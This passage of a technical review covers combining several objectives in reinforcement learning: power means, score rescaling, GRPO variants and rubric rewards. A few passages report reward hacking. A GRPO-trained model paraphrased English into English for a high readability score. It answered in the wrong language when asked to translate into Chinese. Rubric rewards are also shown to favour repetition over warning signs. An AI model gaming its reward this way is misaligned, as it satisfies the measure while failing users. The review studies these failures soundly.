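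3. The algorithm trains the critic to estimate one Q-value per objective, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The target for each estimate is (1 − γ) times the current reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 and a next estimate of 0.5, the target is 0.55. An extra loss term pulls the estimates towards the fulfilments from step 2.
4. The algorithm applies the FPL formula to the critic's estimates and adjusts the actor to raise the result.

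The drone and tokamak studies merged the scores at every time step, whereas BPG merges estimates of long-term fulfilment, so a robot can use some energy now to save more later. In step 4, the algorithm also combines results from many states, using a power mean with exponent 2. This gives the most influence to states where the robot is already doing well, which is the opposite of how "and" treats objectives.

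The extra loss term in step 3 addresses the critic's tendency to overestimate Q-values, a familiar weakness of such algorithms. The actor learns to pick actions with high estimated Q-values, and some of those estimates are high only by mistake. With several objectives, this can direct training to the wrong one. Suppose a robot's true fulfilment is 0.3 for safety and 0.6 for speed. The geometric mean then values a small gain in safety twice as much as an equal gain in speed. If the critic estimates safety at 0.9, a gain in speed looks 1.5 times as valuable as one in safety, and the robot neglects safety.

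The fulfilments from step 2 are usually too low because they come from an earlier policy that acted with added noise, so pulling the critic towards them offsets some of its overestimation. El Mabsout and colleagues tested this on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, after changing a setting that normally keeps the critic's targets stable. Without the extra loss, the average error in the estimated fulfilments was 0.627 after 38,000 steps, which makes them nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra loss reduced the error to 0.146, and a stronger version reduced it to 0.138. An average error of 0.14 is still large enough to confuse two objectives with similar scores, although training with the normal setting might do better.

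### Faster learning on the benchmarks

El Mabsout and colleagues compared BPG with DDPG, SAC and two newer algorithms designed to learn from fewer steps, TQC and CrossQ. They ran each algorithm ten times on each task and counted the simulator steps it needed to reach a given reward. They used the benchmark's original reward for this comparison, although BPG trained on FPL formulas.

| Task and target reward | BPG | CrossQ | DDPG |
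| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LunarLander, 200 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |
| Hopper, 2,000 | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |

BPG also needed 51% fewer steps than CrossQ to balance the pendulum, and it was the fastest on Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target. These are large gains over strong competitors on a measure BPG was not trained to raise.

The study gives more detail on the Hopper, which can total about 1,000 on its standard reward by standing still. The FPL formula takes one power mean of the forward-speed fulfilments for each part of the robot's body and another of the low-effort fulfilments for its three joints, then joins the two with "and". After 48,000 steps, policies trained with FPL averaged 2,288.80 on the standard reward and 0.625 on the FPL formula. Without FPL, the averages were 750.35 and 0.194, and the Hopper often stood still.

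The FPL formula gives a standing Hopper a fulfilment of 0.000038, because its speed scores are almost zero and under "and" low effort cannot make up for them. An arithmetic mean of the same two groups could have given it nearly 0.5. This is the study's clearest example of an aggregation rule showing a failure that the usual score hides.

Training on the standard reward did not leave the Hopper standing still permanently, however. DDPG reached 2,000 on that reward after 154,400 steps, and CrossQ did so after 66,600. The comparison was made at 48,000 steps, when the policies without FPL may have been at an early stage that they would have left later. It shows that FPL got the Hopper moving much sooner, but not that a Hopper trained on the standard reward would never move.

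### What made the difference

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the power mean, because BPG also differs from DDPG in its rescaled Q-values, extra loss and noise in the actor's parameters. The FPL formulas also contain information that the original rewards lack. The Hopper's standard reward measures how fast the robot as a whole moves forward, while the FPL formula scores the speed of each part of its body. This more detailed feedback could speed up learning under almost any aggregation rule.

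A run of BPG with the same fulfilments and an arithmetic mean would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. The comparison "without FPL" doesn't separate them either, because the paper doesn't specify what replaced the formula. Mysore and colleagues' Acrobot experiment changed only the aggregation rule, so it is better evidence for the power mean than the Hopper figures, even though the Hopper figures are more impressive and Acrobot is a simpler task.

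The experiments also provide little evidence about strictness. El Mabsout and colleagues used exponents of 0 and −1, and report that the choice mainly affected how quickly the robots learned, not what they learned to do. These results give no reason to expect safer behaviour from a stricter exponent, but they don't rule it out, because none of the tasks had a safety requirement that a policy could gain by ignoring.

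The experiments also did not test the guaranteed minimum. The Hopper's average score of 0.625 gives an idea of how high that minimum would be. If a single policy had that score, the geometric mean would guarantee at least 0.39 for low effort overall, but only 0.06 for any one of the three joints. With harmonic means, the figures would be 0.45 and 0.22. To check whether the actual values were much higher, we would need the fulfilment of each objective in each run.

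BPG learns quickly, but El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that its final performance is lower, so the other algorithms can overtake it with enough training. This may be partly because BPG optimises its own formula, and a policy that balances speed and effort need not earn the highest standard reward. The extra loss could also limit the policy by tying the critic to the results of older, worse policies. The paper does not separate these causes. For a physical robot, where every trial takes time and wears out parts, fast learning may still matter more than the last few points of reward.

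The speed formula also produced forward movement in HalfCheetah, Ant and a two-legged walker, but El Mabsout and colleagues describe those tests as preliminary and give no figures. The later work by Abdelgawad and colleagues on stable controllers, which shares authors with the FPL paper, is a more substantial follow-up. But its only comparison was between preliminary training on power means and no preliminary training, so it also doesn't show how well an arithmetic mean of the same scores would have done.

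## Putting objectives on a common scale

Rescaling matters for any power mean because the result depends on each score's zero point and units. With one algorithm, rescaled rewards apparently kept the four-legged Ant from learning.

The power mean formula breaks down for negative scores. The geometric mean of −0.5 and −0.5 is 0.5, because the minus signs cancel, so two failures look like a moderate success. The harmonic mean of −0.5 and 0.4 is 4, and raising the second score to 0.6 changes the mean to −6. El Mabsout and colleagues therefore state the properties of power means only for scores of zero or more.

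### Moving the zero

Suppose a balanced robot scores 0.5 on both speed and safety, while a fast robot scores 0.9 on speed and 0.2 on safety. The balanced robot has the higher geometric mean, 0.50 to 0.42. If the designer adds 1 to every score, the fast robot has the higher geometric mean, 1.51 to 1.50. The fast robot has the higher arithmetic mean both before the change (0.55 to 0.50) and after it (1.55 to 1.50).

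The ranking under the geometric mean changes because that mean depends on the ratios between scores. Before the shift, the balanced robot scores 2.5 times as high on safety, and the fast robot scores only 1.8 times as high on speed. After the shift, the ratios are 1.25 for safety and about 1.27 for speed. The ranking reverses once the added constant exceeds 0.7 under the geometric mean, or 1.9 under the harmonic mean. As the constant grows, every power mean with a finite exponent behaves more like the arithmetic mean.

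Halving the shifted scores brings them back between 0 and 1, but the fast robot still wins, and a complete failure now counts as 0.5. Scores therefore need more than a range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 also has to mean complete failure, or the rule becomes much less strict. The priority offset in Fulfillment Priority Logic deliberately uses this effect on one objective at a time.

### Changing the units

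Suppose the second objective is parcels delivered, as a share of a daily target of 60. One robot scores 0.8 on safety and delivers 18 parcels, so its scores are (0.8, 0.3). Another scores 0.45 on safety and delivers 27 parcels, so its scores are (0.45, 0.45). Cutting the target to 20 parcels triples both delivery scores, even though each robot delivers the same number of parcels as before.

| Mean | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.8, 0.9) | (0.45, 1.35) |
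| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Geometric | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Harmonic | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Only the geometric mean gives the same ranking with both targets. Multiplying one objective's scores by k has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its weight by k^p. Tripling the delivery scores therefore triples their weight under the arithmetic mean (p = 1), cuts it to a third under the harmonic mean (p = -1) and leaves it unchanged under the geometric mean (p = 0).

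A fulfilment cannot exceed 1, so the designer would probably cap a value of 1.35 at 1. Capping changes more than the units, because a robot that delivers 60 parcels then gets no more credit than one that delivers 20. Mysore and colleagues point out that clipping a reward this way can change its importance even under a geometric mean, and they suggest using this effect to mark which rewards matter more.

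### From measurements to fulfilments

To score how well the robot avoids people, a designer might start from the closest it comes to a pedestrian. Here are three ways to convert that distance d, in metres, into a fulfilment:

| Closest approach | Clipped line from 0.5 m to 2 m | Sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−4(d − 1.25))) | Threshold at 1 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m (collision) | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
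| 0.8 m | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1.25 m | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 m | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

The clipped line gives a collision the same score as a half-metre miss, so turning a collision into such a miss during training doesn't raise the score. The drone's tracking score had a similar cut-off at 300 degrees per second. The designer decides what counts as failure by choosing the cut-off. If the line started at 0 m, an approach of 0.8 m would score 0.40 instead of 0.20.

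A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, never quite reaches 0 or 1. It still distinguishes a collision from a near miss, but it also gives a total failure a score above 0. If a robot hits someone but scores 0.95 on each of its four other objectives, its geometric mean is 0.35. Doubling the steepness from 4 to 8 lowers this to 0.13. A designer could easily choose the steepness because the curve looks right, without noticing that it also determines the penalty for a collision.

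A threshold scores each objective 1 if the system passes it and 0 if it fails. Every power mean with an exponent of zero or below is then 1 if the system passes every objective and 0 otherwise. The arithmetic mean is the share of objectives passed.

### What a floor does

A floor is a small positive minimum that keeps a single score of zero from making the mean zero. In the drone's reward, the floor came from adding a constant to every score. A designer can also replace every score below the floor with the floor value.

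A floor makes the rule more lenient, by an amount that depends on the exponent and the number of objectives. With a floor of 0.0001, a system that fails one objective completely and is perfect on the rest has a geometric mean of 0.1 if there are four objectives and 0.63 if there are twenty. With twenty, it therefore outranks a system that scores 0.6 on everything. The harmonic mean of the same scores is 0.0004 with four objectives and 0.002 with twenty.

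Replacing low scores with a floor value doesn't change the guaranteed minimum if that minimum is above the floor, because scores above the floor stay the same. Adding a constant ε to every score lowers the guaranteed minimum by ε, but it preserves the reward for small improvements near zero, which replacement removes.

### Scores relative to a group

All these conversions require the designer to know what counts as failure. This is difficult when the scores come from a learned reward model, a neural network trained to predict how people will respond, because those scores may have no natural range. Some methods instead derive the scale from the outputs they are comparing.

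ByteDance puts objectives on a common scale in an online shop, where a model chooses the ordered list of products, videos, livestreams and adverts that a shopper sees. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes the training method, Geometric-Mean Reward Policy Optimization (GMR-PO). For each request, the model generates 32 lists, and reward models score every list on clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases. For each objective, GMR-PO subtracts the lowest of the 32 scores from each score and divides by the gap between the lowest and highest, so the worst list gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then applies a floor of 0.0001 and takes a weighted geometric mean of each list's rescaled scores.

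This removes the problem of units, because multiplying all of an objective's raw scores by 10 leaves the scaled scores unchanged. But the scaled scores only compare lists within the group. The worst of the 32 lists on orders gets 0.0001 even if all of them are excellent, and the best gets 1 even if all of them are terrible. A high combined score therefore doesn't guarantee that a list does well on any objective in absolute terms.

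The method can also magnify trivial differences. With equal weights, coming last on one objective instead of first lowers a list's combined score by 90%, even if the gap between first and last is only noise in the reward model. The objective has no effect on how the lists compare only when they all tie exactly, because they all get the floor and their geometric means shrink by the same factor.

A list that scores worst on every objective can still change the ranking of the others. Suppose raw scores in a group run from 1 to 10 on each of two objectives. After scaling, a list scoring 4 on both has a geometric mean of 0.33 and ranks above a list scoring 9 and 2, which has 0.31. Now add a list that scores 0 on both. The first two lists scale to (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.2), and the second now ranks higher, with a geometric mean of 0.42 against 0.40.

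### When the most variable reward dominates

A related problem arises in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. When there are several objectives, practitioners usually add up the rewards first and compute the advantage from the total.

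Subtracting the average makes each reward's zero point irrelevant, but its units still matter. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the reward with the largest variance within the group dominates the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. The model then learns mostly from the second reward, regardless of which one is more important.

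MO-GRPO subtracts each reward's average and divides by its standard deviation before adding the results. Rescaling a reward therefore no longer changes the combined score. In the example, both correlations become 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this by training small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score. Under GRPO, one of the models, Llama, raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model paraphrased the English sentence in English and scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model acting as judge preferred the GRPO-trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, both rewards rose slightly and the judge preferred the trained model's output 68.8%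 of the time.

When translating into Chinese, the GRPO-trained Llama gave 68.7% of its outputs in something other than Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for other languages cut the GRPO figure to 1.2%, and the judge then rated the two methods almost equally. Repairing the reward therefore worked nearly as well as normalising it, but the designer had to know about the failure first.

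Scaling within each group may not be essential either. When Ichihara and colleagues fixed each reward's average and standard deviation in advance from older translation data, the model did not sacrifice accuracy for readability. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising each group. On a fixed scale, a score also means the same thing for every prompt, although they warn that fixing the scale can make learning unstable when the new data differ from the old.

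Giving objectives equal influence also has drawbacks. On general instructions, with one reward for quality and another for keeping to a reference length, MO-GRPO barely changed either model. Ichihara and colleagues call this the best behaviour when objectives conflict, but they acknowledge that equal weights are a poor fit for priorities such as safety over style. A designer who cared more about quality might reasonably prefer GRPO's result.

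MO-GRPO still adds its normalised scores, so a good result on one objective can offset a bad one on another. Under both GRPO and MO-GRPO, an objective contributes nothing to the advantage if every answer in a group fails it equally.

### Equal scales, unequal difficulty

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrived at nearly the same method in *GDPO*, starting from a different problem. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each answer earns two rewards, each either 0 or 1. GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of 0.71 whether the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so satisfying both objectives counts no more than satisfying one. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gives the better answer 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. It then normalises the summed advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps them from growing as designers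 add rewards.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can separate three answers with equal totals, such as answers with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other. This is wrong for the advantage that training uses. Each answer's reward on the second objective is one minus its reward on the first, so its two normalised values cancel and its advantage is zero.

The measured gains are mostly modest. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools with each method. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% and 76.3%. The largest gain came on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model rewarded for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Accuracy was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and GDPO also led to fewer overlong answers.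 With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the five maths benchmarks.

A common scale makes rewards comparable in size, but some can still be easier to earn than others. Even with GDPO, the small model learned the easy objective first, earning nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps while correctness dropped. With the larger model, lowering the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers exceeded the length limit.

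When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, the larger model's accuracy on AIME with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The untrained model had exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time, so this seems a good trade for anyone who cares more about correctness than length.

### Comparing the methods

*OneTrans-GSR* compares GRPO, GDPO and GMR-PO on ByteDance's shopping data, using the same model and reward models. The figures are gains in the reward models' scores over the lists that the previous system had shown:

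| Training method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 7.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| GDPO | 14.9% | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| GMR-PO | 7.7% | 31.3% | 28.7% |

GMR-PO did best on orders and sales value, but GDPO gained almost twice as much on clicks. These figures are averages over only three days, and the results varied considerably from day to day. *OneTrans-GSR* acknowledges that the averages do not establish a ranking. It also states that geometric aggregation does not guarantee an improvement on every objective.

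Another reason for caution is that these gains are in scores from learned reward models. In a live test, ByteDance compared two versions of its system, one trained with a single reward model for clicks, orders and sales and the other with a group of three. The single-model version had the larger estimated gain in sales value (33.7% against 28.7%) but the smaller gain in actual sales per user (1.41% against 2.63%). Both versions used GMR-PO, so the test doesn't show whether its geometric mean led to more sales than a sum would have.

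## Averages over time and chance that remain

A common scale makes scores comparable between objectives, but each score is usually an average itself. A fulfilment calculated from a Q-value averages over the moments of a run and over all possible runs. A strict rule for combining objectives limits how far speed can make up for danger, but a safe minute can still make up for a dangerous one, and a lucky run for an unlucky one.

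### Failures hidden over time

A normalised Q-value is a discounted average of future rewards, in which the reward t steps from now has a weight of (1 − γ)γ^t. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a robot fails completely at avoiding people for the first five steps, then succeeds completely from then on. Its fulfilment is 0.99⁵, or 0.951. Other patterns of failure are also hard to see in the average:

| When the robot scores 0 (it scores 1 otherwise) | Fulfilment at the start |
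| --- | --- |
| The first step | 0.990 |
| The first five steps | 0.951 |
| Five steps in a row, after the first 100 | 0.982 |
| Every tenth step, beginning with the first | 0.895 |
| Every step after the first 300 | 0.951 |

At ten steps a second, five steps last half a second, which is long enough to run into someone. The last row describes half a minute of perfect behaviour followed by permanent failure. In both cases, no exponent can bring the score below 0.951, because that is the minimum across objectives if the others are perfect. The Q-value does fall as the failure approaches, and in the last case it is 0.634 when the failure is 100 steps away.

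An average over time is reasonable for energy, because low use in one minute offsets high use in another. For safety, a designer may care more about the worst moment. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to train on measures like this. Learning algorithms usually rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the next reward plus the value of the next state multiplied by a discount factor, γ. The paper replaces the addition with another operation. For example, to score a run by its worst moment, it sets the value of a state to the smaller of the next reward and the value of the next state.

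The method works for any summary that an algorithm can update one reward at a time, even if it has to keep several running values. A plain mean needs the number of steps and the sum of the rewards, and the variance also needs the sum of the squared rewards. A power mean over time would need the number of steps and the sum of each reward raised to the power p.

The choice of summary can change behaviour considerably. In a simulated lunar landing, Tang and colleagues found that training on the lowest reward made the lander descend cautiously, while training on the highest made it thrust aggressively and risk more hard landings. When they trained on the sum of rewards minus their variance, the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing well or badly would have brought an unusually large reward or penalty, and the variance term discouraged both.

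One version of this recursion multiplies later rewards by powers of γ before taking the minimum. This works poorly for fulfilments because a robot that scores 1 on each of 300 steps would get 0.05. Taking the minimum of the undiscounted rewards avoids this problem.

Finding the best policy is also harder than scoring a given one. Suppose a robot scores 0 on its first step and then must choose between one final step scoring 1 and ten steps scoring 0.9. The single step has the higher mean from that point on, but the ten steps have the higher mean over the whole run, 0.82 compared with 0.50. Tang and colleagues' equation for the best policy assumes that one policy is best from every state, which is not true in this example.

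Tang and colleagues' method also summarises a single reward over time, so a designer with several objectives still needs a rule for combining them. When outcomes depend on chance, the expected value of a summary can differ from the summary of the expected rewards. They leave a full treatment of this difference to future work.

### A coin toss between two failures

In the earlier example, an operator tosses a coin each morning to choose between a reckless robot, with (speed, safety) scores of (1, 0), and a timid one, with (0, 1). The expected scores are (0.5, 0.5). Every power mean of two equal numbers is that number, so the combined score is 0.5 at any exponent, even though one objective fails completely every day. If the operator instead calculates the geometric mean for each day and then averages over days, the result is 0.

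A balanced robot that always scores (0.45, 0.45) has a combined score of 0.45 under both calculations. This is lower than the coin toss's score under the first calculation and higher than its score under the second. The balanced robot also scores higher under the second calculation with any other exponent below about 0.87. With an arithmetic mean, the two calculations agree, and the coin toss scores higher.

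Fan and colleagues use almost the same example to explain why they chose the second calculation. The literature has a name for each:

- The **scalarised expected return** (SER) averages each objective over runs and then applies the aggregation rule.
- The **expected scalarised return** (ESR) applies the rule to each run and then averages the results.

For any power mean with an exponent of 1 or below, the ESR is never higher than the SER, so a high ESR implies a high SER, but not the other way round.

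According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), the SER criterion fits when the same user runs a policy many times and the results add up. The ESR criterion fits when a policy runs only a few times, or when each run is for a different person. A patient who goes through a treatment once gains nothing from a good average across other patients. By contrast, average power use and average delay are what matter to a company that processes large numbers of videos a day, an example from *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026).

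If the robot must be safe on every run, the ESR is needed, because the SER can be the same for a robot that is always fairly safe and one that is sometimes dangerous. But the ESR is still an average over runs, so a robot that is perfect on 95% of its runs and hits someone on the other 5% can have an expected geometric mean of 0.95.

An ESR of y limits how common bad runs can be. Since no run scores above 1, the share of runs with a combined score below c is at most (1 − y)/(1 − c). With an ESR of 0.95, at most 10% of runs can score below 0.5. A designer who wants a stronger guarantee has to use a strict average across runs too, as Abdelgawad and colleagues did when they combined batches of runs with an exponent of −2.

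### Several timescales at once

A designer can also apply the rule at every time step and add up the results, as the drone and tokamak studies did. Mertens and colleagues recommend this when a single moment matters in itself. For example, one hard collision can injure a passenger in a way that many light bumps do not.

They argue that one problem may need all three treatments, and use toxic exposure as their example. A firm assigns three workers to three tasks each day. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity times (1 − the worker's skill), plus some random variation. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in one day and around a total of 400 in a 30-day month.

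The most toxic task gives the most skilled worker an average dose of 17.5 a day, and would give the other two 28 and 56. Leaving the most skilled worker on it keeps everyone's average daily dose below 25, but that worker's total for the month is 525. Relieving that worker for a day puts someone else above the daily level, so a rule that considers only days would never rotate the staff, while a rule that considers only months would accept a few such days. Mertens and colleagues report that, in their numerical example, the best policy differs for each timescale and differs again when all timescales are considered together. They presented this as a gap in the field at a 2026 workshop, since earlier methods optimise for one timescale at a time.

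### Why the best action can depend on the past

A weighted sum avoids these complications. *AETDICE* (2026) explains that a linear rule gives the same result whether it is applied before or after taking an expectation, so the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single merged reward. Nonlinear rules generally lack this property. Suppose a run brings rewards of (4, 0) and then (0, 4). The total is (4, 4), which has a geometric mean of 4, but each reward on its own has a geometric mean of 0. The Bellman equation adds the value of the next reward to the value of the future, so it would give 0 here. Hayes and colleagues note that many learning algorithms do not work with the ESR for this reason.

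The best action can also depend on rewards already received. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example that uses the minimum as the aggregation rule. The first step brings (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and both lead to the same state. The system then chooses between the same two rewards. If its policy can use the first reward, it can always pick the other one and finish with a total of (4, 4), whose minimum is 4. A policy that depends only on the current state repeats the first reward half the time, so the minimum of its total averages 2.

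The usual remedy is to add the running total of rewards to the state. This is unnecessary if the total is the same whenever the system reaches a given state, as may happen in a fully deterministic environment.

A robot that takes its past scores into account can act less safely. When the score is a power mean of a run's totals, a robot that has avoided people all morning but fallen behind schedule gains more from speed than from further care. The same compensation over time hides a five-step failure, but here the robot chooses its actions to exploit it.

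Vamplew and Foale point out that a policy that depends on past rewards needs a reward signal after deployment, even if the system has stopped learning. Earlier work had overlooked this. The signal is easy to provide in a video game, but a robot that learned to handle fluids in a laboratory may have got its rewards from thermal cameras and motion capture, which a customer's kitchen doesn't have.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards, but this would not help in the example above. The model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), and the system still couldn't tell which objective was behind. Suppose there is also a safe option that always brings (3, 3). A system that can observe its rewards should ignore this option because it can get 4, but a system that has only predictions should take it because its alternative averages 2. Vamplew and Foale conclude that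 if the real rewards will be missing after deployment, designers should train with the predicted ones from the start.

### How much harder the problem becomes

Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the expected geometric mean is hard even when there are few states and no chance is involved. Their proof uses the known problem of dividing indivisible items among several people so that the geometric mean of their satisfaction is as high as possible. Handing out one item per time step turns this into a reinforcement-learning problem. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best division, or therefore to the best policy.

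The SER is easier to optimize, and an efficient method exists for finding its best policy when the number of states is manageable. This may be because, under the SER, giving a cake to one of two people by coin toss counts as giving each of them half a cake, so indivisible items can in effect be divided.

Fan and colleagues also show how much a policy can lose by ignoring the past. In their example, one of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The policy then gives 1 to every user except one. If it uses the record of who has already been served, it can leave out that user, and the geometric mean is 1. If it doesn't, it leaves out the right user with a probability of 1/n. Otherwise someone ends up with 0, which makes the geometric mean 0. Its expected geometric mean is therefore 1/n, which is 0.2 with five users and 0.01 with 100.

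Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, estimates future reward separately for each objective and keeps a running total of past rewards. At each step, it adds the two for each objective under every available action, then picks the action whose totals have the highest power mean. Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-Learning in two small simulated worlds. In one, a taxi carried one passenger at a time on several routes, with one objective per route. Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest geometric mean of the methods compared. The best weighted sum had the highest arithmetic mean but the lowest geometric mean, because no set of weights led the taxi to serve every route. Using the same estimates without the running total also gave a lower geometric mean than Welfare Q-Learning, so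 keeping the total helped here. But a simple schedule that switched between routes every 227 steps did almost as well. In the second world, where a robot gathered three kinds of resource that appeared at random, such a schedule did clearly worse on the geometric mean. Learning slowed as the number of objectives grew, and they left larger problems that need neural networks to later work.

Kim and colleagues write out both orders for power means and acknowledge that standard algorithms do not apply directly to either. They assume an "oracle", a procedure that returns the best policy for a given exponent, and count how often their method has to call it. Their guarantees therefore hold for both orders, but only if someone supplies the oracle. When the available algorithm finds only a fairly good policy, they measure everything relative to that policy. A designer choosing among a few existing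 policies mostly avoids the difficulty, since simulating each one is enough to estimate its score under either order.

### Where in training to merge

With a power mean, what the algorithm optimizes depends on when it merges the objectives. Suppose a robot is fast but dangerous on every odd step and safe but motionless on every even one. Merging at every step with a geometric mean gives 0 throughout, while merging the Q-values gives about 0.5 because each objective succeeds half the time. Merging at every step therefore stops the robot from scoring well by alternating between objectives, but it still averages over time. A robot that fails on safety for the first five steps and is otherwise perfect gets 0.951, compared with 0.975 from merging the Q-values.

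In Balanced Policy Gradient, El Mabsout and colleagues merge the Q-values. A Q-value is an expectation, so at the moment of choosing, the coin toss would score 0.5 and beat the balanced robot. Because the algorithm combines states using a power mean with an exponent of 2, a small improvement in a state with a combined fulfilment of 0.9 counts nine times as much as the same improvement in a state with 0.1. With a harmonic mean, the improvement in the state with 0.1 would count 81 times as much.

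Objectives can also be merged at two later stages, as advantages or as losses. Many algorithms use a critic to estimate how well things will go, then calculate an action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. They then put the advantage into a loss, the quantity that training reduces, and limit how far one update can change the policy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, compared merging rewards, advantages and losses in simulated humanoid robots. They also tested PCGrad, which computes a separate direction of change for each objective and removes the parts that conflict.

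Each robot had to walk as instructed while a user adjusted the weights on five aspects of style, such as energy use, arm swing and smoothness. The table gives averages over three training runs. "Range" is the share of possible combinations of style scores that the robot could match or beat with at least one of 50 sets of weights. "Response" is how strongly a style score rises with its own weight, and "side effects" is how much the other scores change.

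| Simulator | What was merged | Range | Response | Side effects | Walking task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoMotions | Rewards | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.761 |
| ProtoMotions | Advantages | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions | Losses | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.414 |
| ProtoMotions | Losses, with PCGrad | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 0.393 |
| MimicKit | Rewards | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.870 |
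| MimicKit | Advantages | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit | Losses | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.858 |

No merging stage was best on every measure. In ProtoMotions, merging the rewards gave about three times the range and nearly twice the score on the walking task, but more than twice the side effects, than merging later. In MimicKit the differences were much smaller, and merging later gave a wider range and fewer side effects.

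Huang and colleagues suggest that merging early leaves no later step that could stop one objective from interfering with another. That may be right, but this study merged objectives only with weighted sums. An advantage is a linear function of the rewards and the critic's estimates, so with perfect critics, merging rewards and merging advantages would give identical updates. The large gap in ProtoMotions must therefore come from imperfect critics or other details of training, which would help explain why the gap didn't carry over to MimicKit.

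The study did not test power means or the merging of Q-values. A power mean can't be applied directly to advantages, because about half of them are negative. An algorithm can instead take a weighted sum of the advantages and recalculate the weights as the fulfilments change. If the goal is the SER, the correct weight for each objective is the rate at which the power mean rises with that objective's fulfilment. With the geometric mean, a speed fulfilment of 0.8 and a safety fulfilment of 0.2 give weights of 0.25 and 1, so safety counts four times as much until it improves. Huang and colleagues drew their weights at random for each run, so their results do not show how training behaves when the weights shift towards the lowest-scoring objective.

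## Language models trained on several criteria

A robot's designers usually have a handful of objectives, but developers of language models may have twenty or thirty for a single answer, because they often train against a rubric written for that question. As the number of criteria grows, failing any one of them lowers the average less.

### From checklist to reward

Rubrics are useful where no program can check the answer, as with medical advice. A second language model, called the judge, reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The reward is then usually

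R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

where sᵢ is 1 if the judge marks criterion i as present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is negative for behaviour the answer should avoid, and a total below zero counts as zero.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria whose weights total 233. An answer earns 10 points for listing urgent warning signs, 8 for stating that the pain followed an accident and 7 for describing whiplash. Repeating what the patient said about the accident and describing whiplash therefore earns 15 points, more than listing the warning signs.

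In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) also write the basic rubric reward as a weighted sum, although some methods they list learn the aggregation rule or multiply scores for successive reasoning steps. With a weighted sum, a developer can see which criteria an answer missed and can easily add up yes-or-no verdicts. Meeting one more criterion also raises the reward slightly, so the learning algorithm nearly always has some difference to learn from.

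### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions with this kind of reward. The model wrote eight answers to each question, a judge model, Doubao-mini, scored them, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers trained for 300 steps with each of three random seeds.

The researchers measured the result in two ways on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, like those in the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practising clinicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover the main decision, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both.

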